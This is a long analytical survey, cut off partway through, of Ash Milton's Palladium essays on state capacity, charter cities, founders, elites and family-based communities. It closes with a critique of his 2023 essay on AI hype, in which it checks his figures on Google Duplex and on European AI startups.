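# Ash Milton's Palladium essays on state capacity and artificial intelligence

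## State capacity and decentralization: Milton's essays of 2018 to 2020

Ash Milton is an editor and essayist at Palladium, an American magazine about governance. Palladium's *Ash Milton* page lists seventeen signed pieces, published from September 2018 to November 2023. Their subjects include Chinese foreign policy, Pierre Trudeau's Canada, Catholic political thought, the Arctic, organized labor and a priest of the French Revolution. Only one, *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* of August 2023, is mainly about artificial intelligence. Most of the others deal with states, elites and institutions, so a reader interested in Milton's views on AI has to start with his theory of government.

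Jonah Bennett and Wolf Tivy founded Palladium in September 2018, according to Flux's *Jonah Bennett* profile. Its publisher is the American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit. The magazine describes itself as non-partisan and based in San Francisco, and is funded by reader donations and philanthropic grants. It is a small operation. Impala, which republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists $661,500 for the magazine's publications in 2023. Tivy trained as a mechanical engineer. In the Narratives Podcast episode *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* (2021), he recalled deciding that "the biggest problems that we were faced with weren't actually engineering problems", and that other barriers were holding progress back. Milton starts from the same view in his essays, and returns to it when he later criticizes the tech industry's beliefs about AI.

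Milton's byline on the essays of 2018 to 2020 reads "Contributing Editor". In September 2022, Palladium (2022) introduced him as managing editor, and Palladium's podcast page names him as a host alongside Bennett and Tivy.

The early essays are linked by the idea of state capacity, a government's ability to decide on a policy and carry it out competently. Milton uses the term without defining it. Scholars tend to divide it into parts. *Decentralizing for a Deeper, More Supple Democracy* (2015), a review of evidence in the Journal of Democracy, separates five aspects of state strength: authority over territory and people, conflict prevention, policy autonomy and the ability to uphold the law, accountable services, and social learning. A government may be strong in one aspect and weak in another. For example, it may hold its territory firmly but learn slowly from its mistakes, a possibility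 that matters for at least one of Milton's examples.

### The charter-cities argument

In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries host charter cities, new cities with their own laws and institutions. OxPol's *Is The Charter Cities Moment Here?* explains that in Romer's version a foreign "guarantor" country would maintain the city, and its legal and political system would be independent of the host's. In a special economic zone, a more modest arrangement, a state applies different economic rules to an area, often to test reforms. Libertarians liked both because they hoped small self-governing places would let people and capital bypass slow governments.

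Milton (2018), in *Why Charter Cities Won't Lead to Decentralized Government*, argues that charter city enthusiasts had misread their favorite examples, Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Dubai. The Chinese Communist Party directs the strategy behind Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and Dubai belongs to a federation of Islamic monarchies. In each case a single established government guaranteed the zone's institutions and collected the strategic benefit. Milton suggests that such zones may work because of this backing and may not work without it.

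To show why, he divides a project into roles. Somebody must provide territory, which only a state can do at present. Somebody must also provide institutions, meaning a code of law and the people to apply it. A company could do some of this in theory, but in practice states have done most of it. Somebody must then invest, and investors come only if they trust whoever filled the other roles. The Chinese state supplied both the land and the rules in Shenzhen, while in Hong Kong and Macau it took over rules left by another state. The Party leadership felt secure enough to tolerate these experiments, and its position also let it bypass the mid-level governors whose failings had made reform necessary. Milton thinks a leadership that felt less secure would at best have hesitated and met more internal resistance.

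Honduras, the counter-case, had received more attention by 2018 than any other country trying the idea, but its zones (known by their Spanish acronym, ZEDE) had made little progress. Romer had quit after the transparency committee he was supposed to chair never met. Mark Klugmann, a former Reagan speechwriter who sat on the original commission, blamed members of the Honduran establishment who had no stake in the project. Milton goes further, arguing that opposition explains little by itself, since nearly every reform meets it and some governments press on regardless. If officials who want the zones cannot press on, then either colleagues inside the government are obstructing them or they fear losing power to their opponents. Either way, they do not fully govern. The result is a vicious circle in which the bad institutions that a zone ought to remedy prevent the zone from being created.

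Milton allows one large exception for Chinese investment in Africa. Near Lagos, in Nigeria, Chinese investors were building a walled zone with plans for its own harbor, power grid and police force, in a region that many others considered too risky. The host state is weak, but a strong foreign state backs the investors, so the exception still fits the rule's underlying idea that a project needs a secure backer. Milton compares this to colonialism, saying that some colonies suffered under destructive policies while others grew because secure rulers saw them as assets.

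Milton concludes that governments will launch such cities only where they expect to come out stronger. He describes the wave of city-building as "powerful states finding ways to innovate and be more nimble", and thinks the Western advocates' libertarian creed handicaps them. He kept talking to those advocates, however, and in June 2019 he, Bennett and Tivy interviewed Mark Lutter, one of the most active, for the magazine's podcast (Palladium, 2019).

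Milton's evidence on Honduras is thin. It is largely one participant's explanation of why his own project had stalled, and Milton hedges accordingly ("If Klugmann's observations are correct"). The development economist Lant Pritchett, whose objections Lutter summarizes in Cato Unbound's *Charter Cities Aren't Necessarily Last Resorts* (2018), argued instead that a charter city needs a credible promise of legal autonomy from its host and is unlikely to get one. If Pritchett is right, a stronger host would not obviously help, because a government that can override every opponent of a zone can also take back the zone's autonomy. Milton would have to answer that a secure government will keep its word because it expects to profit. That is plausible for Shenzhen, but less reassuring to an investor who must decide in advance.

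According to Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019), Romer came to think that rich countries should acquire the land for charter cities outright. Milton looked instead for a stronger host country.

### Honduras and NEOM since 2018

The best-known Honduran zone is Próspera, on the island of Roatán. A Delaware-based company runs it, and it has about 1,000 residents and hundreds of businesses, according to *Privatized cities are experiments in freedom, not feudalism*, a sympathetic account from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes the Honduran Supreme Court's rulings against the project as final, and Cruz (2026) writes in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the special zones "remain legally void". The zones were also a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns, according to Tercera Información's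 *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account.

Próspera is still operating, however. In July 2026 it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). On July 17 President Nasry Asfura signed an agreement with Próspera. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) asks why a president would lend legitimacy to something unconstitutional. By late September the state's lawyers had filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and Próspera had responded by asking for talks, El Heraldo reports in *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The country's anti-corruption council also wanted talks, within the limits of the court's ruling, according to Ortega (2026) in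 *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*.

A president signed with the zone in July, and by September the state's lawyers were pursuing people connected with it. This clearly illustrates Milton's claim that Honduran leaders could not make the rest of the state follow them, and his forecast of trouble has held up well.

His explanation has held up less well. He attributed the obstruction to rival elites, but judges and voters were responsible for much of it, and they had started before he wrote. The Supreme Court had already struck down an earlier version of the scheme in October 2012, as e-flux's *Charter Citizen* recounts, a ruling Milton omits. A court's power to void a president's favorite project suggests a weak state if strength means leaders' freedom to act, but a stronger one if it means the ability to uphold the law. The case for strength is less convincing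 if the zone keeps operating after a court has ruled against it.

Próspera's survival also fits poorly with Milton's argument in another way. El Mostrador reports that the company is pursuing international arbitration against Honduras, with $10.7 billion at stake. Milton expected stronger states to gain influence where a host was weak. He did not consider a private firm that survives adverse rulings in the host country while it pursues its case before a tribunal abroad. That is some way short of the libertarian dream, but it is closer to "routing around" a government than his essay allowed for, and it has plainly not strengthened the Honduran state.

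NEOM is the harder test because Milton presented it as a likely success of the type. In 2018 it was a Saudi plan for a $500 billion development zone of 26,500 square kilometers on the Red Sea. Crown Prince Mohammad bin Salman had removed his rivals, and Milton judged that the Saudi leadership felt secure enough for controlled reform. By October 2026, work on The Line, NEOM's planned 170-kilometer linear city, had stopped for reasons of cost, engineering and politics, according to *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026). *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (Lrytas, 2026) put the halt at four years or more. A stadium planned for the 2034 World Cup and expected to cost $2.5 billion was also on hold, and sources told Reuters that the Saudis would scrap it (*Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue*, Gulf Times, 2026).

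The Saudi project had the political security that Honduras lacked, but its centerpiece still stalled. This does not strictly refute Milton. He wrote about what "a successful NEOM" would do for the Saudi state, and his main claim is that a secure government is a necessary condition, which leaves room for secure governments to fail. But that makes the claim much less useful than the essay seemed to suggest, because security helps explain how an enormous project gets started but is little help in predicting whether anyone can build it.

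Milton could use a defense of the Saudis from Arab News' *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026). This opinion piece in a Saudi newspaper concedes that NEOM's concept risked outrunning its execution, then praises the kingdom for changing course decisively. The defense has some merit, since a ruler who can shelve his flagship project and stay in power does enjoy the low political risk that Milton described. But if a secure state's successes and its abandoned projects both show capacity, no outcome could count against the theory.

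### Public investment and the loss of competence

In the 2018 essay, Milton takes strong states as given and does not ask how a state becomes weak. Milton took up that question in *Mariana Mazzucato Has Reinvigorated the Most Important Battle in Economics* (2019), a long and admiring review of *The Value of Everything* by Mazzucato, an economist at University College London.

Mazzucato wants to reopen an old argument about who creates wealth and who merely collects it. National accounts use a "production boundary" to separate activities that count as output from those that don't. Statisticians choose this boundary and sometimes change it. In 2013, American statisticians began counting companies' in-house research as output rather than as a cost, which added $400 billion, or 2.5 percent, to measured GDP. A 1993 revision of the international standard did something similar for finance by treating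 the margin between what banks charge borrowers and what they pay savers as a productive service. Mazzucato thinks the accounts have treated the public sector much less favorably, and that politicians have come to believe what the accounts show.

Milton draws two claims about state capacity from her. The first is that public investment creates value early on, when most ventures fail and private investors stay away. DARPA, the American military's research agency, helped develop the internet, the Defense Department created GPS, and a National Science Foundation grant contributed to Google's search algorithm. Two-thirds of the most innovative drugs trace back to research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

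The second claim is that outsourcing erodes the state's own competence. Cuts damage a public service, its poor performance is taken as proof that governments are inefficient, and private firms take over what the public built. Few companies can run a prison or a hospital service, so the same ones keep winning contracts whatever they do. The security firm G4S was fined for at least 100 breaches of prison contracts between 2010 and 2016 and still won new contracts. Milton calls this "a gutting of state capacity" and wants governments to rebuild their own ability to innovate.

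The evidence for the first claim is better. A handful of cases is enough to refute the claim that states cannot innovate, but the review barely covers public investments that failed, and the rate of return can't be calculated without them. The causal order in outsourcing is less clear than Milton suggests. A government that cannot enforce a prison contract may have lacked competence before it hired the contractor. His figure that federal contractors bill at 1.83 times what the government pays its own employees is also not a like-for-like comparison, because billing rates cover overhead as well as pay.

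### Center and periphery

In April 2020, a few months into the pandemic, Milton combined these ideas into a general theory in Palladium's *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization* (2020). He calls the coordinating power in a society, usually the national state, the center. The periphery is everything around it, including local governments, firms and communities. Milton complains that Americans treat the two as opponents in a zero-sum game, whether they are discussing markets and government or cities and the countryside. He thinks each needs the other because each is good at what the other does badly.

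Centers are good at scale and coordination. When local actors lack the means or the information to act together, or when their interests pull against the common good, a center can organize them and sometimes overrule them. It fails by reaching too far. The knowledge needed to plan an economy may sit with thousands of people and be out of reach of any ministry, the difficulty that economists call the calculation problem. A center may also apply a solution where it does not fit, lose the experts who made it work, or fail to notice that conditions have changed. Bureaucracies decay when they lose what Milton calls an owner, somebody able to direct them. (His essays of 2021 and 2023 develop this thought into a theory of founders.)

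Peripheries are good at using local knowledge and experimenting, and because there are many of them, one can fail without bringing down the rest. They fail when a problem requires more scale, information or coordination than they have. In a healthy country, the center allows experiments, the periphery finds out what works, and the center spreads it. This account fits NEOM better than anything in the 2018 essay, since a government that faces little opposition may also hear few corrections.

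China is the first of Milton's two main cases. The Party used its zones to import know-how, much of it from Hong Kong. Leung Chun-ying, later the territory's chief executive, advised on urban reform in Shenzhen and presented Hong Kong as a springboard for foreign investors. The zones also put competitive pressure on the rest of the country without making all of it capitalist; Milton cites the Party theorist Ye Xianming, who calls this introducing "the logic of capital". The Party's fear, which Milton calls a failure, limits this approach. The Party distrusts the people it governs, polices the internet and allows new things only under supervision.

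Taiwan, the second case, relies more on trust. Audrey Tang, a programmer who became digital minister, built ties between the government and g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a community of hackers who write open-source tools for public use. From 2015 the partnership produced two online platforms, vTaiwan and Join, which identify points on which people with different views already tend to agree and work from there toward a common position. According to Milton, about half the population had taken part in platforms of this kind. When COVID-19 arrived, Tang and g0v programmers helped coordinate apps that tracked the supply of face masks in real time, which reduced shortages. Citizens built tools without waiting for permission, and officials scaled up the ones that worked.

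Taiwan's central government also acted directly. It linked health-insurance records to customs and immigration data, and it used people's phones to track those in quarantine. Milton's thesis is that public participation depends on this central action. He does not measure the platforms' effect, however, so readers cannot tell how often a consensus on vTaiwan changed a law that the government would otherwise have passed.

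The 2015 review *Decentralizing for a Deeper, More Supple Democracy* also concludes that decentralization need not weaken a state if it is well designed. Milton goes further in his title, claiming that *only* the state can succeed at it. This follows partly from his definition of success, since he judges decentralization by how well it serves the goals of the whole country. A region that broke away and flourished would either fail that test automatically or count as a new center.

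### The barbell and Silicon Valley

Milton's theory leads him to a bleak view of the United States, which he thinks has no real center. In his account, factions fight for control at the top, and middlemen live off the productive places below. Early in the pandemic, the White House kept changing its message, and manufacturers willing to make tests ran into requirements for emergency authorization. Milton does credit central action where he sees it working, such as the White House's help in launching an open collection of research papers on the virus.

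His remedy is a "barbell" of strong national and local institutions, which would take precedence over certain state governments and over federal agencies that have outlived their use. Federal leaders would first choose partners for their competence, regardless of formal rank. If Los Angeles and Utah can each organize about as many people, for example, federal leaders should deal with the city and the state on the same level. Later, the federal government might let interested cities adopt something like special-zone status, or scale up successful local tools for digital government. Cities could then experiment with housing, land policy, voting methods and data sharing under one light layer of coordination instead of several heavy ones.

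The plan needs a center shrewd enough to spot competent partners and strong enough to defy the middle layers, but Milton's complaint was that no such center existed. Milton suggests solving this by recruiting. China imported expertise from outside the mainland and Taiwan brought in its hackers, so American officials could use the crisis to bring in capable outsiders. That may be right, but American state governments have their own constitutional powers, and Milton does not explain how Washington would get past a state that refused to step aside.

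Milton argues that if no center re-forms, successful local actors have reason to fill the gap themselves, and that the most interesting candidate is Silicon Valley. When the tech sector looks bold and the political sector looks like "a bloated zombie", people start to treat technology as a means of escape. Milton thinks they misunderstand what escape would involve, since secession would not fill the gap. If Silicon Valley built a real alternative, it would not have abolished the center but "created an astonishing fork to replace it", a fork being a copy of a program that others develop in their own direction. Silicon Valley would then have to say what it wanted power for. Palladium lists a podcast episode from a month later in which Milton and Samuel Hammond discuss the related question of whether the Bay Area could remake American politics.

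### How far the cases carry

Milton chooses examples of places that flourished, finds a secure and capable government behind each, and infers that the government was the cause. A fair test would list secure governments that set up zones and count how many of the zones worked. One charter-city advocate wrote in Cato Unbound in 2018 that, apart from China and Dubai, no country had achieved sustained growth through special economic zones, and that India's 2005 law, modeled on China, had changed little in practice. Milton could answer that India passed piecemeal legislation because it lacked capacity. He may be right, but then he needs a way to recognize capacity before the results are known. Causation may also run the other way, since fast growth makes a government secure.

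He concedes much of this in the 2020 Palladium essay. He writes that the United States cannot simply copy either Asian model. China's depends on a kind of control that he dislikes. Taiwan's developed on a small island with a well-educated, homogeneous population, without the problems of order that a huge and diverse country faces. He asks only that Americans take from China the belief that governing can be skillful, and from Taiwan the habit of trust.

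Milton's strongest reply to the objection is probably the American System, the case he spends least time on. Under this nineteenth-century program, the United States used tariffs and public spending on transport to develop its industrial east and its frontier together, so the model would not have to be imported. But this is one more success chosen after the fact, and Milton doesn't compare it with countries that tried tariffs and canals and stayed poor.

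## Founders, elites and families: the essays of 2021 and late 2023

Milton's 2020 plan depended on capable people reaching the top of the American government, but he said little about where such people come from. His first answer, in *The Rebirth of Industrial Mastery* (Milton, 2021), was that founders build competent institutions, and that a society gets founders only if people in authority treat founding things as a worthy way to live. By November 2023 he was looking to alliances of families instead.

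The 2021 essay draws a good deal on the ideas of Samo Burja, who runs the consulting firm Bismarck Analysis and is now Palladium's editor-in-chief. Burja's Great Founder Theory holds that a few people shape history through the institutions they leave behind. On this view, Napoleon's legal code and system of conscription matter more than his victories. In Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020), Milton questioned Burja about the theory and summarized one of its main distinctions, between a "live player" that can do new things and a "dead player" that can only follow the scripts around it.

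### How sanction produces founders

Milton also offers an explanation of why some societies have more founders than others. Most people aren't born knowing what to do with their lives, so they watch what earns praise and prestige, first from parents and later from teachers, employers and political leaders. Milton calls this approval "sanction", and he thinks authorities grant it deliberately. When they reward people who build new things, others see that the risk can be worth taking and follow their example. Talented people learn to stay on established paths when authorities shun or punish those who build.

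The Apollo program is Milton's example of sanction working well. During the Second World War, a generation of American leaders had learned to build organizations quickly, and politicians had met the people who could do it. James Webb, who ran NASA, had been an executive at the Sperry Corporation, and Charles Stark Draper was an aeronautical engineer at MIT. Both had filled similar roles during the war. Politicians put up with the disruption such people caused because they knew what they were getting in return.

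Harvard and Yale are Milton's example of sanction gone wrong. Their students spend years passing tests and collecting volunteer hours, then go into consulting and finance. Firms such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs cultivate close ties with the universities to get a steady supply of anxious, risk-averse recruits. Milton suspects that much of this is inertia, and does not think it is a conspiracy. But the recruits carry their caution into the country's most powerful organizations.

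Milton wants people to work out how sanction functions and build something better, rather than reform Harvard. He thinks sanction is a technology, like the process for making FOGBANK, a classified material for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy once discovered that it no longer knew that process and had to work it out again. Milton thinks would-be founders should get away from the old cues, if necessary by leaving the West for a time, and master a whole field by working in it. Henry Ford, for example, was an engineer at an Edison company before he made cars. Milton suggests that whoever rebuilds American semiconductor manufacturing will probably have to spend a long time in Taiwan.

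Founders who succeed can then grant sanction to others. The Thiel Fellowships, which challenge the belief that every bright young person needs college, are one attempt to do this. Milton doubts that a prize can replace the lifelong bonds that the old universities created. "Disrupting Yale is one thing; disrupting Skull and Bones is another", he writes, referring to a secret society at Yale.

Milton doesn't resolve how founders can gain this authority in a stagnant society. He says they usually gain it only after existing authorities have approved of them, but he also says the authorities of a stagnant society have little reason to approve of anyone new. Going abroad may help a founder learn, but Milton doesn't explain who will welcome that founder home.

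### Dead plans

Milton argues that every institution begins as somebody's plan. The plan rests on relationships and on knowledge that is hard to write down, so it can be lost while the institution continues. Western Union built a telegraph monopoly from the 1850s onward. By the early 2000s it had dropped telegraphy for payment transfers and other services, and it relied partly on what remained of its monopoly power. Its executives could start new projects but could not refound the company. Milton sees the same condition across America, where military decisions serve contractors and universities serve their administrators.

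Western Union is an awkward example, though, because moving into a new business is not in itself a sign of decay. Taiichi Ohno, one of Milton's own heroes, worked for the Toyoda family in textiles and then in engine manufacturing before he designed the Toyota Production System. Milton faults Western Union for losing its leading position in American telecommunications. If that is the test, "dead plan" mostly means disappointing results, and a reader could not use the term to identify a dying institution while it still looked healthy.

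### Elites and the tasks of the state

In Milton's account, every society has some main way of producing surplus wealth, and its elite are the people who decide how to use that wealth, whether or not they own it. Industrialists and landowners own the wealth they direct, while medieval clerics, Chinese party bosses and the most prominent American journalists direct wealth they don't own. The definition is useful because it looks past formal titles, but the journalists are a weak example, since influencing how a society spends its money is not the same as deciding.

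Elites can make two opposite mistakes about planning. They may believe, as Soviet planners did, that a few central bodies can calculate everything, and so waste the skills of an educated population. Or they may notice that plans depend on local knowledge and conclude that nobody can direct a society. Milton had already warned about the limits of central knowledge in his 2020 essay on center and periphery. He now answers the second mistake by arguing that governing is itself a set of specific skills, some of which affect everyone.

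According to Milton, the core tasks of a state are to make law, assign sanction and prestige, control "information and technologies that require a state monopoly", keep other powerful actors aligned and disciplined, maintain the ability to wage war, and defend clients who would otherwise be powerless. He does not say which technologies require a monopoly, or how a government should decide.

The same gap weakens his advice on suppression. Milton writes that elites always have the power to crush new projects, but wise ones save it for "real risks". Frightened elites, he says, use it indiscriminately, and their societies stagnate until someone more open conquers them. This is sensible up to a point, but he also argues that useful disruption looks like a threat to the people in charge. He wants those same people to judge which threats are real, and he gives them no test for doing so.

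### Do the cases support the theory?

Milton writes that Apollo needed "a population that desired such a goal", but the polls do not support this. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the cost, except in a poll taken around the first landing in July 1969, when 53 percent did. Between 45 and 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space. Launius concludes that leaders chose Apollo for Cold War reasons and that the public mostly went along.

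This refutes the claim about the population but not the claim about elites. It may even support the second claim, because it suggests that a small, well-connected group can carry out an enormous project without much popular enthusiasm. It also points to fear of losing to a rival as a cause that Milton underplays, since leaders who have that fear will tolerate a lot of disruption, regardless of how readily they usually grant sanction.

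The career evidence is mixed as well. Bhayani, in *Surveying the Class*, reported that 47 percent of Harvard seniors entered finance and consulting in 2007, but only about a fifth of those seeking full-time work did so in 2009, after the financial crash. The crash eliminated many of these jobs, but it can hardly have erased in two years the sense of prestige that students had absorbed since childhood. Hiring and pay must therefore explain a good part of what Milton attributes to sanction.

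Still, the old pattern has lasted. The Harvard Crimson put finance at 21 percent, technology at 18 percent and consulting at 14 percent for the Class of 2025. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) describes the next class as heading for the same three industries.

Fortune (2025) reports that 17 percent of Harvard Business School graduates planned to start a business, up from 8 percent in 2021. It attributes the rise to AI tools that make starting a company easier and to job cuts at large employers. Milton might not count many of these graduates as founders, since he dismisses the tech sector's founder "brand" as assimilation "disguised as disruption". But if planning a company doesn't make someone a founder, it is hard to see how anyone could identify founders before they succeed.

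Milton certainly picks his founders after the outcome is known. Ford, Ohno and Elon Musk all succeeded, and he does not discuss people who had similar ambition and mastery but failed. Burja admitted a version of this problem in the 2020 conversation, when a listener asked whether societies can train great founders. He mentioned John Stuart Mill, whose elders educated him for greatness, then conceded that we don't necessarily see the children for whom such training failed.

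A fairer test is to study companies that lost their founders for reasons unrelated to the business's prospects. Becker and Hvide (2022) did this in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, using the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. Small startups became less likely to survive, and sales at larger ones fell by about 60 percent on average. Losing a manager who had founded the company did more damage than losing one who hadn't. This is good evidence for Milton's view that founders have something their successors can't easily acquire.

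These companies were very small, however. *Do entrepreneurs matter*, an earlier VoxEU summary of the research, reports that a firm at the 75th percentile had four employees in its first year. A firm of four unsurprisingly suffers when its founder dies, and we can learn little about NASA from that. The evidence for large organizations is mostly anecdotal. In an online discussion of Burja's theory, *Great Founder Theory*, one commenter accepted that a strong founder had mattered to the US Navy's nuclear reactor program but was much more doubtful that one had mattered to Bell Labs.

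### Families instead of founders

The 2021 essay still ends with a "new center" for society, in which confident elites welcome founders and public money backs ambitious projects in energy and materials. Four months later, Milton was less hopeful about existing institutions. In *Liberal Education Is Applied History*, Milton and Pimentel (2021) argue that universities teach whatever suits the people in power, so education changes only when the regime does. Charles Eliot could remake Harvard after 1869 because industrialists had already gained influence in government and among Harvard's alumni. In the fourteenth century, the poet Petrarch ignored the universities and built a network of scholars and patrons, whose ideas reshaped elite education only generations later. Milton and Pimentel recommend Petrarch's approach today, through "private networks and seed institutions".

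Milton (2023), in *You Won’t Survive As Human Capital*, goes much further, arguing that states and corporations treat people as human capital, inputs to measure and train for the organization's own purposes. Three months earlier, Milton (2023), in *You Can’t Trust the AI Hype*, had used the same term without criticism, describing AI as a way to move "human capital" into more useful roles. Now he thinks the arrangement is "incompatible with life", because advanced societies need people but no longer have enough children to replace their populations, and no policy to raise birth rates has reversed this.

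Milton thinks the state cannot help either, because he does not consider it a political community. Aristotle and Cicero assumed that a state manages the common affairs of a people who already share a purpose. Milton thinks that is impossible among tens or hundreds of millions of people. He points to Rome, where the state was at its height under the emperors, although most of the patrician families that had built it were extinct. This repeats the idea of the dead plan, with families in place of the founder. He thinks loyalty to such a state only distracts people from the interests they share with their kin and collaborators.

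Milton hopes for ethnogenesis, the formation of a new people. In this process, a small population finds its own way of making a living, marries within the group and defines itself against its neighbors. He thinks a few hundred to a few thousand families is the right size, because people in a group that size can form real bonds and act together. He expects this to hold even if 100 billion humans one day live across the solar system.

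Milton argues that only human beings can be the agents of history, not technology, institutions, legal mechanisms or the "post-human intelligence" hoped for by AI accelerationists, who want to speed up AI's development. He treats the accelerationists as heirs of H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1945 that humanity would have to give way to some better-adapted animal. Milton writes that no successor has appeared and that there is no "certain pathway to one in the near future". He adds that modern states regard their citizens as replaceable, first by immigrants and eventually by technology.

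His prediction of collapse depends on these brief assertions about the situation in 2023, but he offers no argument that a replacement is impossible. If machines could do the work that people now do, a state with a falling population might carry on, and the contradiction he calls fatal would go away, though his readers would have more reason to worry about their own usefulness.

### The Amish and the numbers

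Milton's main living example is the Amish, who grew from 5,000 to 370,000 people in a century. Their religion commits them to family farms and shared manual labor. Large families push up the local price of land, so groups keep leaving to start new settlements. Work, faith and family reinforce one another, and Milton thinks any lasting community needs this. Its members should earn their living through their bonds with one another, so that nobody gets richer by abandoning those bonds.

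He also sees the Amish starting to fail. In Holmes County, Ohio, some carry smartphones and wear Adidas sneakers, and between a fifth and a quarter of the state's Amish children attend mainstream public schools. Families that give up farming have a quarter fewer children. Milton thinks the Amish need to found more and larger settlements, and that they could keep smartphones safely only on a closed network of their own. He thinks an industrial community could follow the same principle, and he does not want his readers to take up farming. In his view, industry also needs loyal people who can take risks and endure hard conditions together.

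The fertility figure does not establish that leaving farming causes couples to have fewer children. Couples who want fewer children may be more likely to leave, and Amish growth has made land expensive, which may push others out. The example also gives Milton's argument only limited support. The Amish have raised large families and kept a distinct way of life, but they have not founded a state or displaced one. They have grown under the laws and protection of a modern country, which is a more modest achievement than replacing its institutions.

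His historical figures are weaker still. Milton says founding populations have been remarkably consistent in size, but cites 200 or 300 patrician families in Rome, about 8,000 Norman landholders in England, several thousand noble families in France, and 20,000 to 40,000 male citizens in Athens and Sparta. He counts families in some places and individual men in others. The Greek figures come from the cities' peak, and he assumes the numbers were "surely much smaller" at the start. The French ones run to the eve of the Revolution, when by his own account few noble families had feudal roots. A range from 200 families to 40,000 citizens would fit almost any ruling group. History must also contain many groups of a few thousand families that founded nothing, and he would have to count those before concluding that size matters.

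### Whom Milton expects to act

In April 2020, Milton wanted the federal government to rebuild its capacity and bring talented outsiders into "the highest levels of power". By July 2021, he expected the first moves to come from founders working outside existing institutions, though he still hoped those in authority would eventually embrace them. By November 2023, he was telling readers that the regime they live under does not represent their fundamental interests, and that they should look for people to form a new "us" with.

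The change is less abrupt than it looks, because Milton had already written in the 2020 essay that a new center can emerge from a broken country's periphery, giving the American colonies' defeat of Britain as an example. He has always thought that small groups of able people do the important work. He stopped expecting them to work through the American state, but he doesn't point to any event that changed his mind.

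The core tasks Milton listed in 2021 include fighting wars, disciplining powerful companies and controlling dangerous technologies. A few thousand families can't do these things for a country of hundreds of millions unless they come to rule it, as the Normans ruled England. He does not say whether he wants that, or who should do these jobs in the meantime.

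## The August 2023 essay against AI hype

In *You Can't Trust the AI Hype*, Milton asks how anyone can know what AI is good for when so much of what people hear about it comes from an industry that profits from their enthusiasm.

Milton opens with the story of a friend who sold a start-up and took his AI skills to a large company outside tech. The friend had an intern watch footage and label it by hand, and called the result AI. If the company's stakeholders liked it, he could build the technology later. Milton thinks a good part of the tech industry works the same way.

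### Tools and the stories about them

Milton writes that "a tool is what it does", whatever its inventor intended or people imagine it can do. Alfred Nobel invented dynamite for mining, but explosives are also useful in war. A tool gains a function when somebody uses it in a larger process. A new technology has many possible functions, so how it is used depends heavily on the beliefs of the people who choose among them.

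People already held those beliefs about AI, because decades of stories had taught them that computers are smarter than humans and will replace them once they have enough power. They kept believing this through several changes in the underlying technology, including Japan's unsuccessful work on distributed computing in the 1980s. The current method is deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data, and Milton thinks people judge it by the same stories. They expect "real" AI to work without human help, so a product that needs it looks immature or broken to them even when it is useful.

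This premise is sensible, but it applies to Milton's own argument too. If a tool is defined by what it does, we should learn what deep learning is worth by trying it on a range of tasks. Milton reports no such trials and relies instead on company anecdotes, share prices and conversations.

### Why the industry tells the story

Critics use the word "solutionism" for the belief that the most important problems are engineering problems. Milton grants that this attitude helped people see the potential of the early internet. It can also be expensive, as when Elon Musk tried to automate much of Tesla's car production. The robots could not make the small corrections to screws and fasteners that workers made without thinking, and Tesla had to redesign the process.

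The tech industry has an advantage in solving real engineering problems, and often a monopoly on solving software problems. It therefore gains by persuading everyone else that all significant problems are engineering problems. Milton calls an industry that does this an "epistemic cartel". His main examples are venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who promoted "effective accelerationism" to young entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs then start the kind of company these investors know how to evaluate, and early owners can sell to less sophisticated buyers as the valuation rises.

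Milton had already made a similar case against finance. His 2019 Palladium review of Mazzucato begins with Lloyd Blankfein's claim, made soon after the financial crisis when he was head of Goldman Sachs, that the bank's people were among the most productive in the world. In both essays, Milton describes an industry that profits from other people's idea of what counts as valuable.

That is a good reason to check the industry's claims, but it does not make them false. Drug companies gain when people believe a disease is treatable, and sometimes that belief is correct. Milton also uses the word "cartel," but members of a cartel agree to act together, and he describes no agreement. Rival AI companies have strong reason to expose one another's fakes.

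### Checking the hidden labor

To show that companies hide human work, Milton first cites Duplex, a Google service that phoned restaurants in a humanlike voice to book tables. He writes that a year after launch it needed human assistance in 40 percent of its calls. The numbers come from The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Google told the newspaper that about 25 percent of calls started with a human, and that a human intervened in about 15 percent of those that started with the automated system. Fifteen percent of the remaining 75 percent is about 11 percent of all calls, so Duplex relied on humans in roughly 36 percent. Milton describes both figures correctly but adds them as if each were a share of all calls. Futurism made the same mistake when summarizing the article.

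The reason people made the calls matters more than the four-point error. Google said it sometimes used a person because it wasn't sure that a business took reservations, or because the user might be a spammer. Those reasons suggest caution, not necessarily a failure of the software. But in the newspaper's own test, human callers made three of the four bookings its reporters secured. All these figures were four years old when Milton wrote.

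His claim about Europe departs further from its source. He writes that up to 40 percent of the continent's AI companies present themselves as such "while using no machine learning", that is, no software that learns from data. The figure goes back to *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. MMC reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 countries and found evidence that AI was material to what 1,580 of them offered. It rounded this share to 60 percent, though it is closer to 56. MMC did not find that the rest used no machine learning, and some may have used it for something minor.

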